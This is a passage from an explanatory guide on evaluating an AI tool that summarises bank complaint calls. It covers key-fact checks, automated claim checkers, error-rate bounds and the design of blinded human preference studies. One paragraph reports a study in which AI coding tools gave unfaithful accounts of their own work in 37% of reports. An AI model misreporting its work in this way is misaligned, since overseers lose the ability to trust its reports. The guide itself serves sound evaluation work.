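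The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0% is the level expected from guessing and 100% is perfect agreement. On summaries from the system built on GPT-4o, the jury's agreement with the panel was 81% (95% confidence interval 66% to 92%). Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the jury as no worse than a single physician if it fell short by less than 10 percentage points, and it clearly met that standard on these summaries. On the second system, built on DeepSeek-R1, the jury's agreement was 75%, only 2 points above the physicians' average, with an interval for the difference of −11 to 15 points. Because that interval includes shortfalls slightly larger than 10 points, the evidence for the second system is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

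This is good evidence that software can tell whether a listed fact is in a summary, but it doesn't test whether the list is right. The physicians took their key facts from a colleague's discharge summary, written at the time, so anything the colleague overlooked was unlikely to make the list. They could also accept suggestions from a language model, which may include and omit the same facts as the model that wrote the summary. The bank can avoid both problems by having handlers work from the recording without suggestions. Even then, checking a summary against a list of three facts won't show whether it omits any others.

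In the key-fact check, GPT-4o still included only 48% of the key facts when it summarised all of a patient's notes in one step. The researchers' own system, which drafts a summary and then revises it note by note, included 65%.

The list should suit the kind of document. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) defines separate categories of key fact for six kinds of text. The categories for booking conversations include the user's requests, the price and the time, and those for meetings include decisions and proposals. For complaint calls, the bank might use what went wrong, what staff had promised, what the customer lost and what she wants.

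Min and colleagues also found that people agree more on whether a summary includes a listed fact than on whether a sentence is faithful to a long source. Their annotators' agreement was 0.79 for listed facts and 0.58 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both figures may be too high, because the annotators saw a language model's assessment before they answered. Using a list also moves much of the disagreement about omissions to an earlier stage, when someone writes the list.

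### From word overlap to claim checking

For many years, researchers scored summaries automatically by comparing them with a reference text written by a person. The best-known score, ROUGE, dates from 2004 and counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. Suppose the reference is "The bank promised to refund the fee." The false summary "The bank refused to refund the fee" would score higher than the true one "A clerk said she would get her $35 back," because the first shares six of the reference's seven words and the second shares none.

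Overlap is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Grolleau and colleagues note that such scores often fail to track human judgements of factual accuracy. Word matching is also poor at finding omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries in which one summary covered a particular fact and the other did not. Exact matching told them apart with an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

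Researchers then moved to software that tests whether one text implies another, and later to language models that read the source themselves. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that the evaluator that agrees best with human judgement on faithfulness is commonly a language model. Using language models to rate overall quality raises other problems, but a model used as a claim checker only judges whether a given document supports one statement.

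The usual test for claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven collections. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, the best systems scored about 79.5%. One of them, which Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, caught 77% of unsupported claims on average, but only 58% in summaries of news articles and of interviews, and 73% in summaries of meetings.

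Meetings are probably the closest of these to complaint calls. Suppose 100 of the bank's summaries contain 1,000 statements, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker does as well as it did on meetings, where it also wrongly rejected 12% of supported claims. It would catch 22 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 115 of the other 970. A reviewer would have about 137 statements to look up instead of 1,000, but 8 unsupported statements would get through.

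Checkers with similar overall accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they pass. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a far cheaper checker on 495 claims. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, 73.8% and 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims and the cheaper checker passed 23%. A bank that cares more about catching false statements than about saving reviewers' time should choose a checker by the share of unsupported claims it passes.

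Some of the checkers' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two older collections. When two language models agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The adjudicators had read the models' reasons first, which may have swayed them.

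A detector designed for one kind of text may do better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports that AI programming tools wrote about their own work. The paper's detector caught 87% of those claims, compared with 60% for a baseline. The bank can't assume either figure would hold for phone calls, so its validator should test any checker on a few hundred statements that people have already checked against the recordings.

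### True statements that the source does not contain

A check against the source alone counts every addition as an error, even a correct one. Under the convention described by do Rosario and Atef, a true claim that the document does not support should be marked "not supported". Xia and colleagues checked a sample of news summaries by hand and found 163 faulty sentences, of which only 9 were made up. About 19 gave background that the browser's AI had added, and a similar number drew on other material from the same web page. One sentence counted as contradicted because the summary had corrected a mistake in the article.

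Researchers have dealt with this by labeling the additions more finely or by checking claims against more evidence. Annotators for FaithBench, a collection described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), called an addition "benign" if general knowledge supported it and "unwanted" if nothing did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a comparison of human and model summaries, checks each claim against both the source document and web pages.

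Neither is quite right for the bank. The late-fee summary said the customer had banked there for nine years, which she never mentioned. A validator can check that in her account, and if it is true, it does no harm. But if the summary also said that bank policy allows refunds when the app fails, the handler might think a colleague had already told the customer so, even if the policy was stated correctly. It would be safer to keep the mark "absent" and record separately whether the statement is true according to the bank's records. The bank can then decide which additions it wants and instruct the tool accordingly.

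### No serious errors in 300 summaries

Suppose the validator checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that 300 summaries in a row are free of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A perfect result is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 20 customers a month at 2,000 calls. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the true rate by dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked, so the bank would need about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

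Counting statements instead of summaries does not lower the limit on bad summaries. With ten statements in each summary, the validator has found no serious error in 3,000 statements, which puts the limit at 0.1% of statements. That is still about one bad summary in a hundred.

The limit is also looser for any smaller group of calls. If 30 of the 300 were difficult, the tool could make serious errors on nearly 10% of difficult calls and still have a 5% chance of showing none in those 30. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch four out of five, the overall limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

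### Accurate statements in a misleading summary

Another summary of the late-fee call might read: "The customer paid after the due date and is unhappy about a $35 late fee. She mentioned a problem with the app and says that a clerk promised a refund. Her landlord also charged her $60." Every statement is true, and a reviewer could find all four key facts. Yet a handler might well conclude that she is making excuses, when the bank's app had caused the problem.

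Xia and colleagues found shifts of this kind in news summaries. Where an article expressed anger, the summary toned it down 56% of the time. One article began with firefighters bringing a fire under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries put the outbreak first and came across as more fearful, although they added no facts. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports a related weakness in summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians, where language models were poor at capturing personal and emotional information. A complaint handler would want to know some of that information.

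Some distortions are more than a shift in emphasis but less than a clear error. If a customer says that the app failed twice in March and the summary says it failed "repeatedly", a strict reviewer would mark the statement as unsupported and a lenient one would accept it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise more broadly than the source.

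The bank can write some rules about emphasis into its key-fact lists, for example that any loss to the customer must appear in the first two sentences. But it can't write rules for the overall impression a summary leaves, so to learn about that the validator has to ask people who have read the whole text.

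## Running a human preference study

In a preference study, people compare two or more outputs for the same input and say which is better. They judge each text as a whole, including the impression it leaves. The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's output. The win rate depends heavily on how the validator sets up the study.

### What to compare the tool with

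Suppose call takers at the bank typed a short note for the complaint handler before the tool was introduced. To decide whether the tool should replace those notes, the validator should compare the tool's summaries with the notes. If the bank already uses the tool and the supplier offers a new version, the validator should compare the two versions, but a preference for the new one would not show that either is better than a note.

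Notes from the bank's files show what staff write when another caller is waiting. Notes that staff write for the test will probably be better, so the tool will face a harder comparison than it would in real use. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* relays press coverage of a 2024 test of this second kind at ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. Ten staff members and a language model summarised the same documents from similar instructions. Reviewers who did not know AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% and the model's 47%. The model, Llama2-70B, is far out of date, so the scores are little evidence of how current tools would perform.

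The AI system and the human writer should also work from the same information. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physician reports on 120 hospital patients. The AI system received only the data available when the physician wrote the original report.

Comparing a summary with no text at all is awkward because there is nothing to show beside it. The validator could ask handlers whether they would rather read the summary or play the recording, but their answers would mostly reflect their dislike of listening to 22-minute recordings.

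### Who judges and what they see

The best judges are people who will use the text but had no part in producing it or building the tool. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues chose primary care physicians, who receive discharge reports in their daily work, and recruited them from outside both the hospital and the company that built the tool. The judges in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) were less independent. Seven clinicians wrote the human summaries, rated their colleagues' summaries and GPT-4's, and co-authored the paper. For the complaint-call tool, the judges should be handlers, not the developers or the staff whose notes are in the test.

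The validator also has to decide whether the judges get the recording. Without it, they have the same information a handler normally has, but they can't spot an omission that both texts share. Providing the recording might increase the time per comparison from two minutes to 25, so 420 comparisons would take 175 hours instead of 14. A quicker option is to give judges a list of key facts from the call, though this steers their attention towards those facts.

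### Blinding, order and length

Blinding means hiding who or what wrote each text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how much it matters for literary style. In their study, 556 people read pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, although the passages were the same. Bank staff might react less strongly to a label, or in the opposite direction, but an effect of that size would decide most close comparisons.

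Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues told their judges which report was the AI's and which was the physician's, to give them a known reference. The AI reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30. The researchers concede that they could have hidden the labels and that doing so would have strengthened the comparison.

Judges may recognize who wrote a text even when the labels are removed. Shemtob and colleagues concealed the authors and gave GPT-4 and the clinicians identical instructions to write about 100 words, yet raters identified the author correctly 89.8% of the time. A validator should ask judges to guess the author after each choice, then check whether the result holds for the choices where they guessed wrongly or weren't sure. Only 43 of the study's 420 ratings fell into this group, too few to show much.

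The order of the two responses should be random, which is easy to arrange. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a large collection of human choices between AI responses, annotators favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points. They may have been biased towards whichever response came second, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the software shuffles the order for every comparison, neither cause can consistently favour one system.

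Length is harder to deal with, because people often prefer longer texts and longer texts are sometimes better. One option is to match lengths. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) restricted the human articles to 250–400 words, so that the human articles in the comparison averaged 351 words and the AI articles 334. But if the staff notes run to 60 words and the tool's summaries to 150, that difference is part of what the bank would be buying, and matching would remove it from the comparison. The validator could run the main comparison at natural lengths and repeat it on a subset of pairs with similar lengths.

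### Separate scores or one overall choice

Judges can pick the better text overall, or score each text on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers. The researchers prompted a language model to carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers chose between pairs of outputs, and on others they scored each output against a detailed checklist. Their choices favoured the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist scores, counting ties as half. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and completing a checklist took 4.7.

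Some of that advantage may come from length, since the better outputs were usually longer. The researchers reversed which output was longer, had lawyers judge 300 pairs again, and estimated that length could account for about two-thirds of the preference above chance. The weak result for scores may also be specific to these checklists.

Scores have the advantage of showing what the judges liked or disliked. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, rated by clinicians who did not know who had written each one. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both kinds, so the totals alone would have suggested no difference. The separate scores showed that the AI summaries were less complete but more concise. A further question about trust showed a larger difference, with both reviewers trusting the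 physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

For the complaint-call tool, it would make sense to ask handlers which of two summaries they would rather work from, then have them score both for accuracy and completeness. The choice is quick to make, and the scores help explain it.

### The emergency department study

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*. An emergency physician's note usually opens with a "one-liner", a single sentence on the patient's history and reason for coming in. The researchers had GPT-4o write one-liners for past visits, using notes from the patient's previous hospital stay. They gave it a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because spelled-out terms might have revealed that a machine wrote the sentence.

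Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared these sentences with the ones the treating physicians had written. They saw the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the same notes the model could draw on. The two sentences appeared side by side in random order, without authors' names. The physicians rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on three qualities and chose the better one or declared a tie.

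Across 99 cases, physician raters preferred the model's sentence in 50 and the physician-written sentence in 38, and rated 11 as ties. Excluding ties, the model won 50 of 88 comparisons (56.8%, 95% interval 46.4% to 66.7%). The interval includes 50%, so the result is consistent with an even split. If the raters had no preference overall, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time.

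The ratings favoured the model much more clearly:

| Quality | Model | Physician | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.07) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.74) |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.35 to 0.99) |

These results are compatible because a choice records only which sentence was better, while a rating also records by how much. Suppose reviewers had rated the model's sentence 2 points higher in the 50 cases it won, 1 point lower in the 38 it lost, and equal in the rest. The win rate would still be 56.8%, and the average difference would be (50 × 2 − 38 × 1)/99 ≈ 0.63 points, which happens to match the study's overall difference. A bank that worries mainly about very bad summaries should look at the size of the gap as well as the number of wins.

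### What to do with ties

The study's headline depends on what happens to the 11 ties:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50/88 | 56.8% |
| Count each as half a win | 55.5/99 | 56.1% |
| Count only outright wins | 50/99 | 50.5% |
| Count ties as successes | 61/99 | 61.6% |

Physicians preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the alternative in 38, and rated the two equal in 11. From these results, a supplier could truthfully advertise that physicians found the model's sentence at least as good in 62% of cases, while a sceptic could reply that they preferred it in barely half. The validator should report all three counts so readers can work out either figure.

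Ties matter more when they are common, as they are on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three sets from the site were ties. In a sample they labelled by difficulty, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions. How close the two models were in the rankings made little difference to how often they tied.

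The bank might see the same pattern. Almost any summary will do for a simple call about one late fee, so handlers would call many of those comparisons a tie. Suppose they tie 60 of 100 calls, prefer a new version on 24 and prefer the old one on 16. The new version's win rate is 60% without ties but only 24% across all calls, and most of those 24 calls may have been difficult ones.

### How many comparisons are enough

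Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of untied comparisons:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²).

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of announcing a preference that doesn't exist. The value of z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a preference that does exist, and is 0.84 for 80% power. If the true win rate in the emergency department study is 56.8%, then δ is 0.068 and

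n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.068²) ≈ 420.

With the same share of ties, that means about 470 cases. A study with 88 untied comparisons has about a 25% chance of detecting a preference of this size.

| True win rate | Untied comparisons for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Lee recommends first estimating that distance with a pilot of 30 to 100 untied comparisons. But a win rate from 50 comparisons has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a sample size based on it could be badly wrong. The bank would be safer deciding what win rate would justify a change. If it would switch versions only for a true win rate of 60% or more, about 200 untied comparisons would be enough.

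Finding no significant difference between two texts does not show that they are equally good. *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style* reports a blinded comparison in which clinicians preferred the model's draft 43 times and the human one 35 times, with 12 ties. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the model's drafts were "noninferior". But the model's win rate excluding ties is 55%, with an interval of roughly 44% to 66%, so clinicians could still prefer the human drafts overall.

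To show that a tool is no worse, the validator has to define "no worse" in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* reports a trial of this kind, and the researchers registered their plan publicly beforehand. Suppose the bank requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 45%. The emergency department study would pass at 46.4%, and the study of clinicians' drafts would narrowly fail. Anyone who set the limit after seeing these results could choose one that passed both studies or failed both. If handlers truly had no preference, the bank would need about 785 untied comparisons for an 80% chance of passing.

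### One reviewer per case or several

All these sample sizes hold only if the choices are independent. A standard formula for 88 independent choices gives the interval published for the emergency department study, but 21 physicians made those choices, each judging between one and ten cases. If a physician always favours sentences that list medications, ten choices from her give less information than one choice from each of ten physicians.

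The correction is the same as for loans that tend to default together. If each judge makes *m* choices and any two choices by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the validator divides the total number of choices by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.05 and ten handlers make 42 choices each, their 420 choices count as 420/3.05 ≈ 138 independent ones. Spreading the same 420 choices over 42 handlers, ten each, more than doubles that to about 290.

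Researchers disagree about whether several people should judge the same call. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) recommends more raters per item. It simulated comparisons between models using real ratings of social media comments, which the original raters had judged in batches. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) also supports using several raters. The reliability of one person's ratings of a text was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74.

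Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They recommend one rater per item when the budget is fixed, so that the study covers as many documents as possible. They also recommend that the same rater see every system's output for a document and that all raters do equal work. They caution that other tasks may need a different design.

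The choice between judging more calls and having more handlers judge each call depends on whether the preferred version varies more from call to call or from handler to handler. The bank won't know this in advance, so it could have three handlers judge each of 60 calls and one handler judge each of the rest. It would then learn how often handlers disagree without needing three judgments on every call.

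Golchini and colleagues had only one physician review each case, so it is unknown how often a second physician would have chosen differently. The physicians varied widely in how strictly they rated, but this has a limited effect on the comparison because the same physician rated both sentences in a case, and a strict one would mark both down. Differences in preference matter more, because a different physician could have reversed the choice.

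### Exclusions and missing information

The physicians in the emergency department study completed 111 reviews. The researchers excluded 12 because the main complaint given to the model differed from the one in the physician's sentence, so the two sentences were about different problems. The exclusions are defensible, but they could have changed the result. If the reviewers had preferred the physician's sentence in all 12, the split would have been 50 to 50. If they had preferred the model's sentence in all 12, the model would have clearly won, 62 to 38, with an interval of about 52% to 71%.

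The true effect was probably less extreme. Still, some of the 12 may have been cases where the physician learned from the patient that the recorded complaint was wrong, which is when a human-written sentence is most valuable. A validator should write the exclusion rules before the study starts and report the result with and without the excluded cases.

The 99 remaining cases have a related weakness. The treating physicians had examined and spoken to their patients, but the reviewers had only the notes, so a correct detail learned at the bedside could look like a mistake. One reviewer preferred the model's sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen", but the reviewer could know only what the notes recorded. The model wrote from those same notes, so its details were easier to confirm. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimates of the model's advantage "likely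 upper bounds".

The bank could make the same mistake. An employee who took a call may have had the customer's account open and written down a second late fee that nobody mentioned. A judge with only the recording would think the note was wrong. The validator should give judges the account record too, or remove details that only one of the writers could have known.

### From pairs to a ranking

With several systems, the validator needs a way to combine the pairwise results. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

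P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the bank compares its staff notes with two versions of the tool, using 100 untied comparisons for each pair.

| Comparison | Observed wins | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Version A against staff notes | 60 to 40 | 60% |
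| Version B against version A | 60 to 40 | 60% |
| Version B against staff notes | 69 to 31 | 69% |

If the staff notes score 0, version A scores about 0.40 and version B about 0.80. The model fits these invented results well, and could have predicted the last row from the other two. It would fit badly if handlers preferred B to A, A to the notes, and the notes to B, because no set of scores can produce circular preferences. It can also hide differences between kinds of call, such as version A being better on short calls and version B on long ones.

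The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, with half the weight of an ordinary result. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties, although in one simulation of text generation they performed well until about half the comparisons were ties.

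Close rankings can also be fragile. Huang and colleagues found that removing the most influential 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, were much more stable.

A ranking does not show whether any of the systems is good enough. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 5, 5.40 and 5.80 would fit the bank's results just as well as 0, 0.40 and 0.80. Version B could rank first even if all three texts shared the same serious omission. Chatbot Arena fixes one older model's score at 1,114, but that number is arbitrary. The bank could create a more meaningful reference point by including summaries that experienced handlers had already checked against the recordings and accepted as adequate. If version B usually beat those, that would be some evidence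 that it is adequate too, but the standard would come from the handlers' checks, not from the ranking.

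## What a preference establishes and what it misses

Suppose 30 of the bank's complaint handlers compare summaries of 400 calls from the current version of the tool and a new one. The software shuffles the order and hides which version produced each summary, and the handlers prefer the new version in 60% of untied comparisons. If the handlers and calls were typical, other handlers would probably also prefer the new version more often on similar calls. The bank doesn't yet know why the handlers preferred it, or whether both versions left out something the handlers needed.

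### When liking is most of what matters

Sometimes the bank needs to know little more than which draft people prefer. Suppose the tool drafts two letters to the customer with the late fee. Both offer her $95 and give the same reasons, but one opens with an apology and the other with a history of her account. The bank wants to know which letter customers would rather receive, and the best way to find out is to ask some of them. Asking customers is also the best way to learn which letter is easier to read, although a customer who finds a letter easy to read may still misunderstand it.

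This works only if the two drafts match in substance. If one also promises payment within two days, customers will probably prefer it whether or not the bank can pay that fast.

Language models are poor substitutes for human readers on questions of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on pairs of texts where the choice depended on subjective preference. On average, the models picked the text that people preferred 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

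An average preference can also hide a large minority who disagree. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much each feature of a response affects users' choices when the other features stay the same. They estimate that a user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the response without the table. They also estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji. A bank that sends every customer the same style of letter should check how many readers disliked the winning style as well as how many chose it.

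### How little factual errors cost

For a summary of a complaint call, accuracy matters more than taste. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much accuracy affects people's overall scores. They collected 900 texts written by four language models and by people, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever they thought important.

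The researchers then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

overall score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀).

Here *b* is the expected score of a text with no errors, each *e* records whether the first group found a given type of error, and each *w* is the number of points that error takes off the score. The weights were fitted with the Lasso, which sets a weight to zero if it adds little to the fit. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the source text lowered it much less. The other four types were the rarest, so the data provide little evidence about them.

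Factual errors may have had little weight in the scores because the people giving them noticed the errors and didn't mind, or because they didn't notice them. A second experiment suggests that people often fail to notice. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and new crowdworkers marked errors in the responses. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

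| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what the experiment was about. But the gap is too wide for this to fully explain it. Even for responses written with no special instruction, the crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did.

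Assertive responses also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether assertiveness made a text seem better or better texts seemed more assertive.

A complaint handler could make the same mistake. "The app failed on the due date" reads better than "The customer says the app failed, possibly on the due date", and a handler without the recording cannot tell which summary is closer to what the customer said.

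One remedy is to have judges look for errors before they choose. Some of the crowdworkers checked for errors before giving an overall score, and their scores matched the errors more closely than those of people who had not checked. Giving the bank's handlers a list of key facts could have the same effect, but the result would then reflect the preferences of careful readers, which may differ from those of busy ones.

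### Length and confidence in newer data

The models in that study are old, but two analyses from late 2026 examine similar questions with much more data. Both use chatbot answers rather than summaries.

In the Arena votes, accuracy mattered more than any other feature. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score each response for accuracy from 0 to 10. For an average user, a response that scored 7 beat an otherwise identical one that scored 3 in 73% of choices. But a 10 beat a 7 only 57% of the time, while a response one standard deviation longer than the other won 60% of the time. So users penalize bad errors, but when both responses are fairly accurate, extra length can matter more than extra accuracy. About 16% of users seemed to give accuracy no weight, although some of that may be due to the model's scoring mistakes.

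Here, by contrast, assertive wording made a response very slightly less likely to win, at about 49%, when accuracy was held constant. This is good evidence that a confident tone does not reliably win votes on its own, but it doesn't test the more worrying 2023 finding that confidence makes errors harder to notice.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they want from an AI system with what they score highly. In late 2023, 1,396 people rated the importance of various qualities and then scored 29,347 responses. They gave factual and informative answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness. Yet of the 12 text features measured, length was the most strongly linked to the scores. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. People also perceived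 longer responses as more factual.

Longer responses may merit some of the preference they receive because they can hold more information. In Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers' choices, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons.

Handlers may not share this taste for length, since they have to get through many summaries a day. In Chen and colleagues' data, participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. Their general ratings of what mattered to them did not predict this. The bank would therefore learn more by asking handlers what they would change about a particular summary than by asking how much they value accuracy or brevity.

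### Five models against human summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a large comparison from June 2026, found that people clearly preferred human summaries to those of recent models. It used five collections: Chinese web novels, research papers that journalists had rewritten for the public, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, all among the best available that spring, though their developers have since released stronger ones.

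For each of 1,820 source texts, three crowdworkers saw the human summary and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing who wrote them or that one writer was human. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. The human summary ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

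The separate ratings show where the advantage came from. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence.

The researchers also checked whether the models might have seen the human summaries in their training data. They hired 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI, allowing up to two hours for each. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections.

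Earlier studies found the opposite or little difference. The paper cites a 2023 study by Pu and colleagues in which people preferred model summaries, and a 2024 study of news summaries in which models roughly matched professional freelancers. Hosking and colleagues also reported that human-written texts scored lowest overall, but this holds only among people who had checked for errors. In that group, the human texts scored 0.01 points below the next-lowest writer's. Among people who gave only an overall score, the human texts came third of five.

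The researchers attribute the conflict to the way a single overall choice mixes fluency with content. Models write smoothly, so people who give only an overall verdict may prefer a smooth summary that leaves things out. This is plausible in general, but it fits the researchers' own results poorly. The 66% to 90% comes from their overall ranking, which is also a single overall choice, and human summaries still won.

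The explanation could still hold if rating the four qualities first made people think harder about content before they ranked the summaries. The priming effect from 2023 makes that plausible. Testing it would have required a second group that ranked the same summaries without rating them first, which the researchers didn't include.

Differences in the source material may explain more. Some older collections of news stories have poor human summaries that are not hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues note that those in one popular collection, CNN/DailyMail, are known to contain stray website text. Official summaries of EU law set a much higher standard. The source texts in the 2026 study were also often long, and length seems to hurt models. When automated judges scored summaries of research papers, human summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and by 0.54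 for the longest.

The choice of judges probably mattered too. The 787 candidates had to rate 20 sets of summaries, and the researchers kept only the 167 whose ratings correlated at 0.65 or more with an expert's on all four qualities. The experts held doctorates in relevant fields, so the screening favoured people who judge summaries as an academic would. Their judgement may be a good standard for faithfulness, but an unscreened group might have given fluency more weight.

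Model age and summary length are easier to rule out as explanations. The 2026 models were newer than those in the earlier studies, which should have helped them. The human summaries won even though they were shorter relative to their sources.

The source material and the judges together seem a better explanation than the form of the question, though no study has varied one of these while holding the others fixed. For the bank, the 66% to 90% range is weak evidence in any case, because none of the five collections contained conversations and the human writers had far more time than the bank's call takers do.

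### Readers with different needs

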